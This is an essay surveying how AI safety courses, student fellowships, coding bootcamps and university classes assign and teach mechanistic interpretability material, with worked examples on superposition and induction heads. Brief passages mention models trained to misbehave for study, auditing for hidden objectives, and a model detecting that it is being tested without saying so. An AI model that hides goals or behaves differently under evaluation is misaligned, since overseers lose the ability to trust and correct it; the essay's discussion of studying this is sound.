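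The first half of the unit is BlueDot Impact's *How does AI think?*, in a copy of 16 July 2026. It has four core items:

- *What Do Neural Networks Really Learn?*, a video
- BlueDot's explainer
- *Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, an interview
- *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, a critique

BlueDot allows 35 minutes for all four resources. If the explainer takes 15, that leaves 20 for the other three, so participants presumably get excerpts. Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, co-wrote *A Mathematical Framework*. The course includes an interview with him but does not list the article, even as optional reading. Alexander's essay has moved to the optional list, where most of the other titles are critical of interpretability.

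The second half, BlueDot Impact's *Interpretability in practice*, survives in a copy dated 26 April 2026. It allows an hour for five core readings. Two are about probes: one introduces the method, and the other applies it to hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. A third covers monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. The other two cover "model organisms", which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them, and auditing a model for a hidden objective.

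This reading list defines the subject more broadly than the earlier ones. Monitoring a model's written reasoning requires no access to its activations. Probes use activations, but they can show that a layer contains some information without explaining how the network computes it. Participants can therefore finish the core readings with a good idea of how to detect a model's misbehavior but much less idea of what a circuit is. The unit's only articles from the Thread, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, are optional readings in this half.

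Leaving out the older articles has not shortened the course's reading much. The two halves together take 95 minutes to read, the same time Ngo had allowed for the core readings in late 2022. The outline in BlueDot Impact's *The technical challenge with AI*, from 2 May 2026, gives two hours for the whole second half, so about half of that time probably goes to exercises.

A participant can still take up circuits research after a shorter introduction that assigns none of the original articles. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a participant with a background in software engineering writes that the interpretability unit changed what they were working on. They were drawn to the idea of reading a neural network's source code and had started a project on circuits. This is weak evidence about the readings, because it comes from one enthusiastic graduate who had done some reading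 beforehand.

Explainers go out of date too. The one on the July 2026 list calls Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from early 2024, "one of the largest LLMs currently in existence". *Zoom In* is older, but its examples come from an image classifier that readers are unlikely to mistake for a current model.

### Superposition in the article and in the explainer

In *Toy Models*, Anthropic's researchers train small networks on artificial data to find out when superposition occurs. TYPE III AUDIO, which recorded the article for BlueDot's participants, reproduces the introduction. According to it, superposition requires sparse features, meaning each is absent most of the time. Superposition also makes features interfere with one another, so the network needs a nonlinear step, such as setting negative values to zero, to filter out the interference.

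A small calculation shows why both points matter. In the earlier example, a two-neuron layer stores three features as arrows 120 degrees apart. Each feature is present with probability *p*, independently of the others, and should read 1 when present and 0 when absent. The layer could instead give two features a neuron each and always read the third as 0. The table compares the average squared error of the two methods, summed over the three features.

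| Arrangement | Average error | If *p* is 10% | If *p* is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features stored, the third ignored | *p* | 0.100 | 0.500 |
| Three features stored, no filter | 1.5*p*(1 + *p*) | 0.165 | 1.125 |
| Three features stored, negative readings set to zero | 1.5*p*²(1 + *p*) | 0.017 | 0.563 |

The last row comes from averaging the error over the possible cases. With no feature or one feature present, the filter removes all the error. With two present, each reads ½ instead of 1, for a total error of ½. With all three, the arrows cancel, every reading is 0, and the error is 3. The average is therefore ½ × 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + 3*p*³, which simplifies to the formula in the table.

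Storing the third feature always does more harm than good without the filter. With the filter, superposition is better when each feature is present less than about 46 per cent of the time, and far better when features are rare.

BlueDot's explainer keeps the basic definition of superposition, that a model stores more features than it has neurons. It also keeps the article's caution by presenting superposition as one hypothesis about why neurons have several meanings. Its example, a neuron that responds to animal faces and cars, also appears in *Zoom In*.

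BlueDot's version leaves out why superposition works. It describes superposition as "cramming" several features into a neuron, but doesn't mention that the features need to be rare, that they interfere with each other, or that the network has to filter out the interference. It also doesn't explain that features are directions, so readers can't easily picture how three of them fit into two neurons.

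This makes the next part of the explainer harder to understand. BlueDot correctly says that a sparse autoencoder has to keep most of its neurons inactive, and that this encourages each one to specialise. The constraint makes sense because only a few features are present in any one input. A reader who doesn't know that may think the constraint is just an engineering trick that happens to work.

The March 2024 discussion task required participants to name two features that a language model would be likely to store in superposition and explain why. Chess openings and bread recipes would be a good answer, because they rarely appear in the same passage. Someone who had read only the explainer could guess a pair but would have no basis for explaining the choice.

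BlueDot could have included the missing points without making the text much longer. *CAIAC Papers Week 4* (2025), a reading group's summary of *Toy Models*, covers sparsity, interference and nonlinear filtering in two sentences.

The explainer does have advantages for a course on AI safety. To show why mixed neurons might be dangerous, BlueDot imagines one that represents hairdressing 99 per cent of the time and deception 1 per cent. It also discusses why developers don't simply train models without superposition, which a newcomer might well ask. Researchers have done this in toy models, but in a large model it would probably reduce performance too much.

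The explainer is also much quicker to read. The student group allots 15 minutes to all of it, and only about a quarter of the text deals with superposition and its remedies. Ngo had allowed an hour for excerpts from *Toy Models* alone. *Toy Models* also requires more preparation. One student's notes, titled *Toy Models of Superposition*, begin with the hypothesis that networks represent features as directions and the question of when individual neurons are special among those directions. In the video *A Walkthrough of Toy Models of Superposition*, Nanda and Jess Smith concentrate on the main ideas and offer to cover the rest in a second part.

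Participants in the AI Alignment course can get some of the missing material from *Zoom In* and Alexander's essay. In the Technical AI Safety course, the essay is optional, and neither *Zoom In* nor *Toy Models* is on the reading list.

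## Do student-run fellowships choose their own readings?

Students run AI safety fellowships at many universities, usually as weekly discussion groups outside the official curriculum. Most groups that name a source for their readings started from somebody else's list. The two alignment lists that the Centre for Effective Altruism (2023) recommended to organisers were closely related. Student groups at Harvard and MIT had adapted Ngo's curriculum to make one of them, which was designed to be read during the session.

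### The Harvard and MIT version

The two groups tried their version in autumn 2022 and described it in *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*. The programme has eight two-hour meetings, and participants do all the core reading in the room. They read one text in silence, discuss it, and go on to the next. The organisers thought people understood the readings better and had better discussions than in the previous spring, when Harvard had set the readings as homework. Participants rated the Harvard groups 8.6 out of 10 on average. However, about 40 per cent of people had dropped out and only about 65 per cent answered the final survey, so the score may be too high.

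This format limits what a group can assign. Most of the readings take no more than 20 minutes, and slower readers needed about one and a half times as long as faster ones. Ngo estimated 35 minutes for *Zoom In*. If that is a fast reader's time, a slow reader would need more than 50 minutes while the others wait. Harvard printed the further readings for people who finished early, so an optional text was probably more likely to be read there than in BlueDot's online course.

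The organisers suggested stopping partway through *Toy Models* to discuss it, which only makes sense if everyone is reading it. It was therefore probably a core reading, although Ngo's own list of late 2022 had it as further reading. BlueDot made it core in 2023. It is unclear whether the students' version influenced this, but Ngo had helped them with their version, and the course put it on its own website.

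The Harvard students did choose their own readings when they met among themselves. According to *Announcing the Harvard AI Safety Team*, members spent about an hour of each meeting in the group's first semester, in 2022, reading whatever the leaders picked, including Anthropic's research on transformers. The group's co-founder doubted that this would have worked without several members who already knew the field well enough to pick good texts. The group planned something "AGISF-ish" for newcomers.

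Many student groups copy Ngo's reading list, partly because choosing papers for newcomers takes knowledge that a new group may not have.

### Copies of BlueDot's course

The Toronto group TAISI calls its autumn 2025 curriculum "(almost) a copy" of BlueDot's alignment course and says it copied the material for ease of access. The eight weekly topics include interpretability in week 6. If the readings also match, TAISI's participants had *Zoom In* as a core reading while BlueDot was already running its Technical AI Safety course without it.

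Northwestern's *Spring 2025 AI Safety Fellowship* (2025) also drew most of its material from BlueDot, but it ran for six weeks with about an hour of reading a week. BlueDot allowed two hours for the core interpretability readings alone. The Northwestern organisers must have cut a good deal, and they may have dropped some texts only because they were long.

The Carnegie AI Safety Initiative's *AI Alignment Reading Group* (2025) at Carnegie Mellon is the clearest example of a group editing the readings it borrowed. Its organisers told participants in the first session that the programme would be "roughly based on AISF", meaning BlueDot's course. The agenda for 28 March 2025, *Mechanistic Interpretability*, starts with BlueDot's explainer, *Zoom In* and Scott Alexander's essay, in the same order as BlueDot's course.

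The group then added two items from the Transformer Circuits Thread. It gave *Scaling Monosemanticity* ten minutes, enough to look at some of the features but not to read the article. The other item, if time allowed, was a short report on crosscoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders that researchers can use to find differences between two models. Theories of how interpretability might make AI safer came last. The agenda does not list the critique of those theories that was a core reading at BlueDot, but its further readings include one on Google DeepMind's decision to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

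Participants did no preparation, so they had to fit everything into two hours. The first four items took 80 minutes. *Zoom In* got 30 minutes, apparently including discussion, which is less than Ngo had allowed for the reading alone.

### Signs of copying

Not every group names its source. The *Spring 2025, 8 Week Curriculum* (2025), a Google document without a group's name on it, has three core readings on interpretability:

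1. *Zoom In*, 35 minutes
2. *Toy Models of Superposition*, up to the end of its third section, 30 minutes
3. *Towards Monosemanticity*, 30 minutes

The document is probably from Columbia. It has a week 0, and the Columbia group's page for the same semester, CAIAC's *Technical Fellowship*, refers applicants to "Week 0" of its curriculum. The document's order of topics also fits *CAIAC Papers Week 4*, a Columbia participant's notes from October 2025, in which interpretability comes between forecasting and control (keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is not aligned).

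BlueDot assigned the same three articles in the same order in 2024, but this is weak evidence of copying because the articles are well known and appear in order of publication. Less famous readings provide stronger evidence. For its optional introduction to machine learning, the spring 2025 document lists a text by Ngo, videos by the YouTube channel 3Blue1Brown, a chapter of *Machine Learning for Humans*, a five-minute CodeBasics video on self-supervised learning and a lecture on reinforcement learning. In autumn 2024 the Brown University group BAIST (2024) listed all of these in the same order, followed by a video on transformers. Many people would think of 3Blue1Brown, but two organisers are unlikely to have independently picked the same CodeBasics video and put it in the same place. Both groups probably took the sequence from Ngo's curriculum or from a copy of it.

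Groups copied their publicity too. Columbia's description of its fellowship is almost word for word the one that Harvard's group, later named AISST, used in spring 2024 in its *Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Both list four topics, including eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows. If the spring 2025 document is Columbia's, the group advertised this topic but hardly taught it, since the document includes it only in a further reading for week 7.

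At least one policy programme also borrowed from Harvard. The Berkeley group BASIS states that it adopted its autumn 2025 policy syllabus from Harvard's and added material of its own.

A copied list can still change from one semester to the next. The Columbia participant's notes for October 2025 cover "the two papers we examined", *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity*. The group may have dropped *Zoom In* over the summer, or the participant may have left it out of the notes. The notes also describe the geometric patterns that features form and how a network can compute with features in superposition. *Toy Models* covers both topics after its third section, where the spring assignment ended, so either the group lengthened the excerpt or the participant read past it.

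### Ten lists can be one decision

Suppose that ten fellowships all have *Zoom In* as a core reading. Organisers may broadly agree on it, so that any of them who thought about it would choose it with a probability of 80 per cent, or they may be divided, with a probability of only 40 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate how much copying matters. If all ten fellowships chose independently, the same choice by all ten would be about 1,000 times as likely under broad agreement as under divided opinion. If one fellowship chose and the other nine copied it, that result would be only twice as likely.

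An organiser is twice as likely to choose *Zoom In* when there is broad agreement as when there is not. Ten independent choices are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely, which would be very strong evidence of agreement. But if nine organisers copied the tenth without thinking about the article, the ten lists together are still only twice as likely, so they are no better evidence than one list.

Most real organisers probably fall between these extremes. If each of the nine copiers has a 10 per cent chance of reconsidering the article and otherwise keeps it, each keeps *Zoom In* with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.98 under broad agreement and 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94 under divided opinion. The ten lists are therefore 2 × (0.98 ÷ 0.94)⁹, or about 2.9, times as likely under broad agreement as under divided opinion. The table gives the result for other chances of reconsidering.

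| Chance that a copier reconsiders the article | How many times likelier the ten lists are under broad agreement | Number of independent lists that would be equally strong evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 | 1 |
| 10% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 19 | 4.3 |
| 100% | 1,024 | 10 |

Removing an article is different because an organiser has to decide to do it. In this example, a copier removing *Zoom In* is as strong evidence as an independent organiser never choosing it. Either event is three times as likely if opinion is divided, however rarely copiers reconsider. In practice, a removal is weaker evidence, since a group with only an hour for reading may remove an article that its organisers like.

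The campus lists that have *Zoom In* as a core reading all seem to go back to Ngo or BlueDot. Carnegie Mellon's organisers said theirs does, and Toronto's probably does too. The spring 2025 document opens with Ngo's introduction to machine learning, closes with Ngo's guide to careers and gives *Zoom In* the same 35 minutes that Ngo did. These lists are therefore mainly evidence of one decision, Ngo's promotion of the article to core reading in October 2021. Later organisers could have reversed it and mostly didn't, but keeping a reading takes no effort. Harvard's fellowship page for spring 2026, AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, still gives autumn 2023 as the date of the most recent round, apparently because nobody had updated the line.

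### Readings that students chose themselves

Outside the AI safety groups, a student could build a session on whatever article seemed most interesting. Setpal's *Introducing Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) covered *A Mathematical Framework* and *Towards Monosemanticity* for Purdue's machine learning club over two meetings in February 2024. Ngo and BlueDot never made *A Mathematical Framework* a core reading.

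Setpal worked through the algebra for a transformer with a single layer of attention heads. The model's output is a sum. One term connects the current token directly to the prediction and roughly captures which tokens tend to follow which. Each attention head adds another term with two separate parts. The first determines which earlier tokens the head attends to, and the second determines how a token affects the prediction once the head attends to it. With the attention pattern fixed, everything else is linear, so the effects of the heads add up. Machine learning students could be expected to follow this, but most fellowships also have to cater for people who know less mathematics.

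Among the AI safety fellowships, MIT's has moved furthest from Ngo's list. *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of the MIT group MAIA, still has eight weekly meetings and no homework, but it combines interpretability with evaluations (tests of a model's behaviour). The *Week 6* overview begins with the case for interpretability by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It then covers attribution graphs (diagrams of how features influence one another and the model's answer to a particular prompt) and natural language autoencoders (a newer method for describing a model's internal activity in words). Such methods can show, for example, that a model has detected that it is being tested, even when its output doesn't mention this. The week ends with Neel Nanda's counterargument that interpretability will never reliably catch a deceptive AI and should be one safeguard among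 several.

MAIA's learning goals reflect this change. Participants should be able to describe "at a high level" what the methods have revealed and to argue both for and against relying on them to detect deception. Ngo had asked whether people believed the circuits hypothesis, a claim about how networks work, but the main question at MIT is whether the research will be useful for safety. Participants can answer that without knowing what superposition is.

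*Toy Models*, *Towards Monosemanticity*, *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* are among the 15 further readings. Because the last of these, Anthropic's main collection of findings from attribution graphs, is only a further reading, participants probably learn about the graphs from a shorter account. One text from the Thread, Olah's *Interpretability Dreams*, is among the eight recommended readings, which rank above the further readings. It is an informal 2023 essay on the ultimate purpose of the research. Neither group includes a Distill article.

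The organisers revise the week often. A few months earlier, in the spring version of MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the week covered attribution graphs, simple probes, evaluations and auditing models for hidden problems, but not yet natural language autoencoders.

Even so, MIT's students built on an existing list. MAIA's *Week 3*, on models that learn the wrong goals, has four core readings, three of them from 2024 or 2025. Below them are all seven readings from the corresponding week of the spring 2025 document. One is listed as recommended, and the other six make up the entire further list. The seven include a recorded conference talk on power-seeking, which two groups are unlikely to have chosen independently. The organisers seem to have chosen a new core and kept the old readings below it.

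The interpretability week may have a similar history. Of the three core readings in the spring 2025 document, *Toy Models* and *Towards Monosemanticity* are now further readings at MIT. If MIT once assigned all three, its organisers have since dropped the third, *Zoom In*, entirely.

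## How do interpretability bootcamps use the articles?

Bootcamps usually last two to six weeks, and participants spend most of each day writing code. They may read an article to prepare for this work, or they may reproduce one of its results in code as an exercise. They can spend a day or more on the ideas in *A Mathematical Framework* without opening the article, so a count of assigned readings leaves out one of its main uses.

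### From MLAB to REMIX

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, ran the first Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) with Lightcone Infrastructure in January 2022. *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (Habryka and Buck, 2021), published two months earlier, outlined a provisional plan that did not mention interpretability. The plan had one week on PyTorch, a programming library for neural networks, one on building transformers and one on training them.

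*Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley* (Buck and Nadeau, 2022) describes a bootcamp that included interpretability in all three weeks. Participants built an image classifier called ResNet in the first week and tried interpretability techniques on it. They did the same with GPT-2 in the second week and returned to transformers in the third. The ResNet techniques may have come from Distill, whose interpretability articles were about image models, but the published schedule lists no articles.

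Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who designed the curriculum with Ned Ruggeri, wanted people to learn by implementing small things. He thought this would teach them faster than reading papers or trying to replicate whole ones, because they would find out sooner whether they had understood. Participants programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and also had daily lectures and readings. It is unclear what the readings were, since Redwood shares the curriculum only on request.

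Some of the 28 participants were surprised that the main curriculum covered so little alignment. Shlegeris replied that alignment research on machine learning systems takes much the same skills as understanding those systems in general. He made an exception for interpretability, which he considered a good way to learn how models work. So MLAB used interpretability partly to teach machine learning, whereas Ngo's course presented it as a possible contribution to safety.

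For the second MLAB, in August 2022, Redwood planned more systematic material on transformers because its staff had been doing their own research on them. *Apply to a small iteration of MLAB in Oxford* describes a later two-week version with three days on transformer interpretability. Participants still built a ResNet, but the listed schedule no longer included interpreting it.

Redwood's next programme, the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX), was about interpretability alone. It was a month-long research programme in the winter of 2022–23 that began with a week of training. In the schedule in Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues (2022), *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)*, participants replicate results about induction heads on the Tuesday. On the Wednesday they test the explanation of those heads with causal scrubbing,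 Redwood's method for automatically deriving tests from a proposed explanation, which can refute the explanation but not confirm it.

Distill's Circuits thread appears in the announcement only as a standard of thoroughness. Redwood had worked out how GPT-2 Small predicts who receives something in a sentence, but admitted that its explanation was much less comprehensive than Distill's explanation of how an image model detects curves. Shlegeris also warned applicants that Redwood had picked behaviours it expected to be easy to explain. He called this "streetlight interpretability", after the person who searches only where the light is good.

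### How ARENA took over the format

The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), founded by Callum McDougall, is now in its ninth round. In their review of the second round, held in May and June 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall say ARENA was modeled mainly on MLAB and Jacob Hilton's online deep learning curriculum. Participants spent eight days on transformers and mechanistic interpretability, and much of the material came from Neel Nanda's open tutorials. Unlike Redwood, McDougall published the exercises, so other groups could reuse them.

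ARENA's 2023 round also had reading groups, but the organisers found them poorly connected to the exercises. For the next round, they planned weekly readings that would match the code. In its call for the ninth round (October and November 2026), ARENA promises "a short selection of required readings" to inform the exercises, but does not list them. The preparatory reading and exercises take about eight hours and cover PyTorch, linear algebra and similar subjects. In the published programme, the articles therefore at most supplement the coding exercises.

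The articles' results are a more established part of the curriculum. An undated copy of the exercises for ARENA 3.0, probably from 2024, has eight sets on transformers and interpretability. ARENA required only the first two, in which participants build a transformer and find induction heads in a small model. Participants could then choose among the other six, one of which is based on *Toy Models*. BlueDot Impact's *Transformers and Mechanistic Interpretability* divides the ARENA sets the same way.

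| Programme | Material from the Thread | When | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLAB, January 2022 | None named | – | Daily readings of unknown content |
| REMIX, winter 2022–23 | Induction heads | Second and third days | Exercises for everyone |
| ARENA 3.0 exercises, about 2024 | Induction heads | Second set of the interpretability chapter | Compulsory |
| ARENA 3.0 exercises, about 2024 | Superposition | After the two compulsory sets | Optional, one of six |
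| ARENA 9.0, autumn 2026 | Induction heads | Week 1 | On the week's topic list |
| ARENA 9.0, autumn 2026 | Superposition | After the core exercises | Optional |

On the 2026 schedule, one of the first-week exercise topics is "In-context Learning and Induction Heads", which is also the title of the 2022 Anthropic article by Olsson, Elhage and colleagues.

Some groups that use the exercises add their own readings. A member of one study group, on a page titled *ARENA*, recommends *A Mathematical Framework* and *Scaling Monosemanticity* alongside them. Others rely on earlier courses. In summer 2025, OAISI's two-week *Alignment Research Bootcamp Oxford* was aimed at people new to mechanistic interpretability and asked for basic familiarity with AI safety, for example from the AI Safety Fundamentals course. Participants who had taken that course had probably already come across *Zoom In*.

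### Finding an induction head

The compulsory exercise on induction heads comes from the two-layer models in *A Mathematical Framework*. In these models, a *previous-token head* in the first layer records which token came before each position, and the induction head in the second layer relies on that information.

Suppose a text consists of the tokens A, B, C and then A again. After the first layer, the residual stream contains the following information:

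| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None |
| 2 | B | "The previous token was A" |
| 3 | C | "The previous token was B" |
| 4 | A | "The previous token was C" |

At position 4, the induction head attends to position 2 because that position contains the record "the previous token was A". The head then copies the token at position 2, which makes B the likely next token.

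A single layer could not do this. Without the records, position 2 contains only B and no sign that A came before it. A search for A would lead to position 1, and copying from there would produce another A. Elhage and colleagues call the cooperation between the two heads *K-composition* because the first head supplies part of the "key" that the second head uses. A key is the description of a position that a head compares with what it is looking for.

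In the first exercise set, ARENA's participants build a transformer, including its attention heads. In the second, they use TransformerLens, a library by Nanda for reading and changing a model's activations, to work out which heads in a trained two-layer model are induction heads.

arena-in-12-weeks' *Opening the box*, an unofficial companion to the exercises, introduces induction heads with a puzzle about a sequence of fifty random tokens that appears twice in a row. A model can only guess at the tokens in the first copy, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it would be right about once in 50,000 tries. In the second copy, a model with induction heads can predict almost every token, and it can't be relying on grammar or facts because random text has none.

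The repetition also determines where an induction head should attend. Position 51 contains the same token as position 1, so the head should attend to position 2. From position 52 it should attend to position 3, and so on, always 49 places back. A participant can measure each head's attention to the position 49 places back and pick out the heads with the highest scores. A head that always attended 49 places back would also score well, but changing the length of the sequence would distinguish it from an induction head, which should attend 29 places back when the sequence has thirty random tokens.

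Attention alone does not prove that a head does the copying. Another unofficial guide, *ARENA week 4 • Intro to Mech Interp*, describes three levels of evidence: attention patterns provide clues, attribution measures how much each head raised the score of the correct next token, and weights reveal the mechanism. Participants can use the weights to check whether a head tends to copy the tokens it attends to and whether it looks for the information written by the previous-token head.

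Another test is ablation, which means removing a component to see whether the behaviour depends on it. If the explanation is right, removing the previous-token head should also stop the unchanged induction head from working, because its search would no longer find any records.

These tests take longer to run than to read about. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes the interpretability exercise in Hilton's curriculum, which took its writer about eight hours, most of them spent on ARENA's material. Ngo allowed 90 minutes for an in-depth reading of *A Mathematical Framework*. That article covers more than induction heads, but running the tests gives a reader many more chances to discover a misunderstanding.

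This is partly because of how McDougall's team writes the exercises. They start by replicating a paper in code. According to ARENA, they then identify the ideas each piece of code requires and try to write exercises that test one idea at a time. Participants can often see from an error message or a wrong plot which step they got wrong, whereas someone who misreads the article may finish it without noticing.

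In Anthropic's exercises accompanying *A Mathematical Framework* on the Transformer Circuits Thread, readers choose the individual weights of attention heads by hand so that the heads carry out a given algorithm. This tests whether they can build a mechanism, whereas ARENA's participants have to recognise one that training has produced. In an exercise on the blog Fruit of Preterition, readers design an induction head from two attention layers, with a diagram borrowed from ARENA to explain the goal.

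One weakness of the exercise as an introduction to research is that participants already know the model contains induction heads and roughly how they are supposed to work. Real heads only approximate the idealized algorithm. REMIX participants spent the day after their replication trying to refute the explanation. ARENA's published description of the compulsory sets includes no comparable step, so its participants may learn how to confirm an explanation before they learn how one can fail.

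### *Toy Models* as an optional exercise

In the optional set on superposition, participants replicate Anthropic's results and then train sparse autoencoders to recover the features. The network at the centre of *Toy Models* is small enough to write on one line:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Here x is the list of features. The matrix W compresses it into fewer dimensions, and Wᵀ converts the compressed version back into an estimate of each feature. The network then adds an adjustment, b, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. In the earlier example of three features stored as arrows in two dimensions, WᵀW is the table of readings, with 1 on its diagonal and −½ everywhere else.

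To replicate the article, a participant trains such networks on artificial data and varies how often the features occur. The participant can then plot the columns of W as arrows and watch superposition appear as the features become rarer.

A sparse autoencoder then has to recover the original features from the compressed activations alone. Because the participant made the data, they can check whether it has found them. Nobody knows the true features of a large language model, so this exercise is useful to do before reading *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

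Even so, none of the ARENA versions described here treats superposition as equally essential. In the 3.0 material, McDougall's team recommended it to "theorists / mathematicians" and other sets to people who preferred experiments or engineering. According to Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety*, it became set 1.5.4 after a reorganisation in 2026. The sections on probing and circuits come before it. BlueDot's March 2024 discussion groups probably had to read *Toy Models*, while participants in a technical bootcamp could skip the subject.

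### ARENA in 2026

The curriculum now has five chapters:

- Chapter 0: Deep learning fundamentals
- Chapter 1: Transformers and interpretability
- Chapter 2: Reinforcement learning
- Chapter 3: Evaluations of language models
- Chapter 4: Alignment science

The last chapter is new and, according to ARENA, has five exercise sets, on emergent misalignment, the science of misalignment, interpreting reasoning models, "LLM psychology" and investigator agents. The interpretability chapter also gained sets on linear probes, attribution graphs and activation oracles. ARENA recommends building a transformer before starting any of the new sets, but it describes the set containing induction heads only as useful groundwork for some of them, so someone studying alone can now reach much of the recent material without having found an induction head.

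ARENA's in-person programme has become more competitive while staying about the same size. The table combines ARENA's reports on rounds 4.0, 5.0, 7.0 and 8.0. The figures for 6.0 come from the 7.0 report.

| Round | Date | Applications | Participants | Overall enjoyment, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 2024 | Not known | 33 | 9.1 |
| 5.0 | 2025 | About 330 | 28 | 9.3 |
| 6.0 | 2025 | About 280 | 27 | 8.7 |
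| 7.0 | January to February 2026 | About 370 | 29 | 9.7 |
| 8.0 | May to June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 8.8 |

In ARENA's eighth round, participants' average confidence in identifying circuits rose from 4.3 to 7.9 out of 10, compared with a rise from 4.2 to 8.7 in the seventh. Participants rated their own skills, and ARENA did not compare them with a similar group that studied another way. The ratings also don't show which exercises helped.

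Interpretability was the favourite part of the curriculum for 15 of the 29 participants in ARENA's seventh round and 9 of the 26 in the eighth. Some participants in the eighth round said that they and others had got through only about half of the intended interpretability material. One asked whether ARENA should put less emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities were changing.

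O'Rourke and McDougall suggested in 2023 that mechanistic interpretability was popular with new researchers partly because programmes like theirs had produced so much teaching material about it. If they were right, participants' high ratings may partly reflect good exercises, and are weak evidence that the subject deserves so much of their time.

At the end of ARENA's eighth round, six people had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had received their offers before the programme began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which came about because the candidates were at ARENA or in the London office that hosts it.

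### Image models at ML4Good

ML4Good, a bootcamp with French origins, followed MLAB but spent more time on concepts and welcomed beginners in machine learning. An undated day list from ML4Good has interpretability on the second day and "theoretical" interpretability on the sixth. Participants learned about convolutional networks, which are commonly used for images, on the first day and transformers on the third, so the first interpretability session was probably about image models, as at the first MLAB.

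The French organisation EffiSciences prepared a textbook that suits this order, and ML4Good used it in 2023. Its chapter on vision interpretability, *AI Safety 101*, grew out of a course for master's students at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The course had ten two-hour sessions and drew on AGI Safety Fundamentals. The chapter introduces nine papers, including *Feature Visualization*, the activation atlas article, *Zoom In* and a study of early vision from the Circuits thread. It also briefly mentions *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* and *Multimodal Neurons*.

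This gave Distill's image research a much larger place than it had at ARENA, but students learned about it through an explainer. As alternatives, the chapter covers Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that contributed to a classification, and Network Dissection, which labels neurons by comparing their responses with annotated images. So the French students had more to compare *Zoom In* with than Ngo's participants had in 2021.

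The textbook team planned a separate chapter on transformers. It is unclear whether the vision chapter stayed in ML4Good's later material or was included in the AI Safety Atlas, a later online textbook. O'Rourke and McDougall mention that ML4Good asked to use parts of ARENA's material for a round in 2023. ARENA's interpretability exercises were about transformers, but ML4Good may have wanted other parts of the curriculum, so the request does not show that it had dropped image models.

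## What do university courses assign?

Interpretability seminars account for most university assignments of Distill and Thread articles. General machine learning courses spend a few sessions at most on interpretability, and most assign nothing from either venue. There is little evidence about AI safety courses taught by faculty. Many university instructors do interpretability research themselves. Unlike the organisers of most student fellowships, they have their own literature to assign and do not need to borrow a reading list.

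### Seminars while Distill was publishing

Satyanarayan's MIT lecture *Model Interpretability*, from 2019 or later, covered three Distill articles: *Feature Visualization*, the activation atlas article and *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, which Satyanarayan co-wrote. The slides don't show whether students had to read any of them.

Distill had a smaller place in MIT's *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, a practical course of seven sessions in January 2020 for up to 30 students. The third session covered what a network represents internally. Students read part of a survey on analysing language models and two studies by David Bau, one of the instructors. Olah's work on feature visualization was optional, as were papers on probes and on concept activation vectors, which measure how much a human concept such as stripes influences a prediction.

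The second session was about explaining individual predictions, for example with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most affected the output. Its reading list includes a text on feature attribution by Pascal Sturmfels, almost certainly the article that Distill had published earlier that month. Many attribution methods compare the input with a "baseline" that stands for missing information. If the baseline is a black image, some of these methods can assign no importance to black pixels, even when the model relied on them. Sturmfels and his co-authors examined how much the choice of baseline matters. Their article has little to do with Olah's research programme, so a course could assign Distill without teaching features and circuits.

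### Circuits in week 11

Harvard's students reached circuits near the end of a course about a different problem. Harvard University's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) was mainly about explanations for people who have to decide how far to rely on a model, such as doctors. Hima Lakkaraju and the other instructors had already covered several ways of producing them:

- LIME makes many small changes to an input and fits a simple model to the way the output responds.
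- SHAP divides a prediction among the input's features. Each feature gets its average contribution over all the orders in which the features could be added.
- Counterfactual explanations describe a change that would have reversed a decision, for example the extra income that would have got a loan approved.

Week 5 covered how such methods fail. One reading showed how to fool LIME and SHAP, and another proposed sanity checks for saliency maps.

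In week 11 the class read *Zoom In* and Olah's essay on interpretable bases, both core readings on Ngo's list a few months earlier. The third text was about Tracr, a tool that turns a program into the weights of a transformer, so that researchers can test their methods on a model whose workings they already know. Neither of the other two texts disputes the claims in *Zoom In*. But unlike most fellowship readers, these students had already spent a week on explanations that looked convincing but were wrong.

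Other courses have added mechanistic interpretability. In 2024–25, the University of Cambridge taught a module on explainable AI with eight topics, none of them mechanistic interpretability. Its 2026–27 module, *Explainable & Interpretable Artificial Intelligence*, has nine, including an introduction to mechanistic interpretability and a topic on applications to AI safety.

### Two explanations for skewed features

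Bau moved to Northeastern University and taught an interpretability seminar there in autumn 2024. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024), a chapter for the class, traces feature visualization to a 2009 paper by Dumitru Erhan and calls Olah's 2017 version "excellent". It then discusses *Multimodal Neurons* alongside Bau's method of labelling neurons and a study that searches language models for meaningful neurons.

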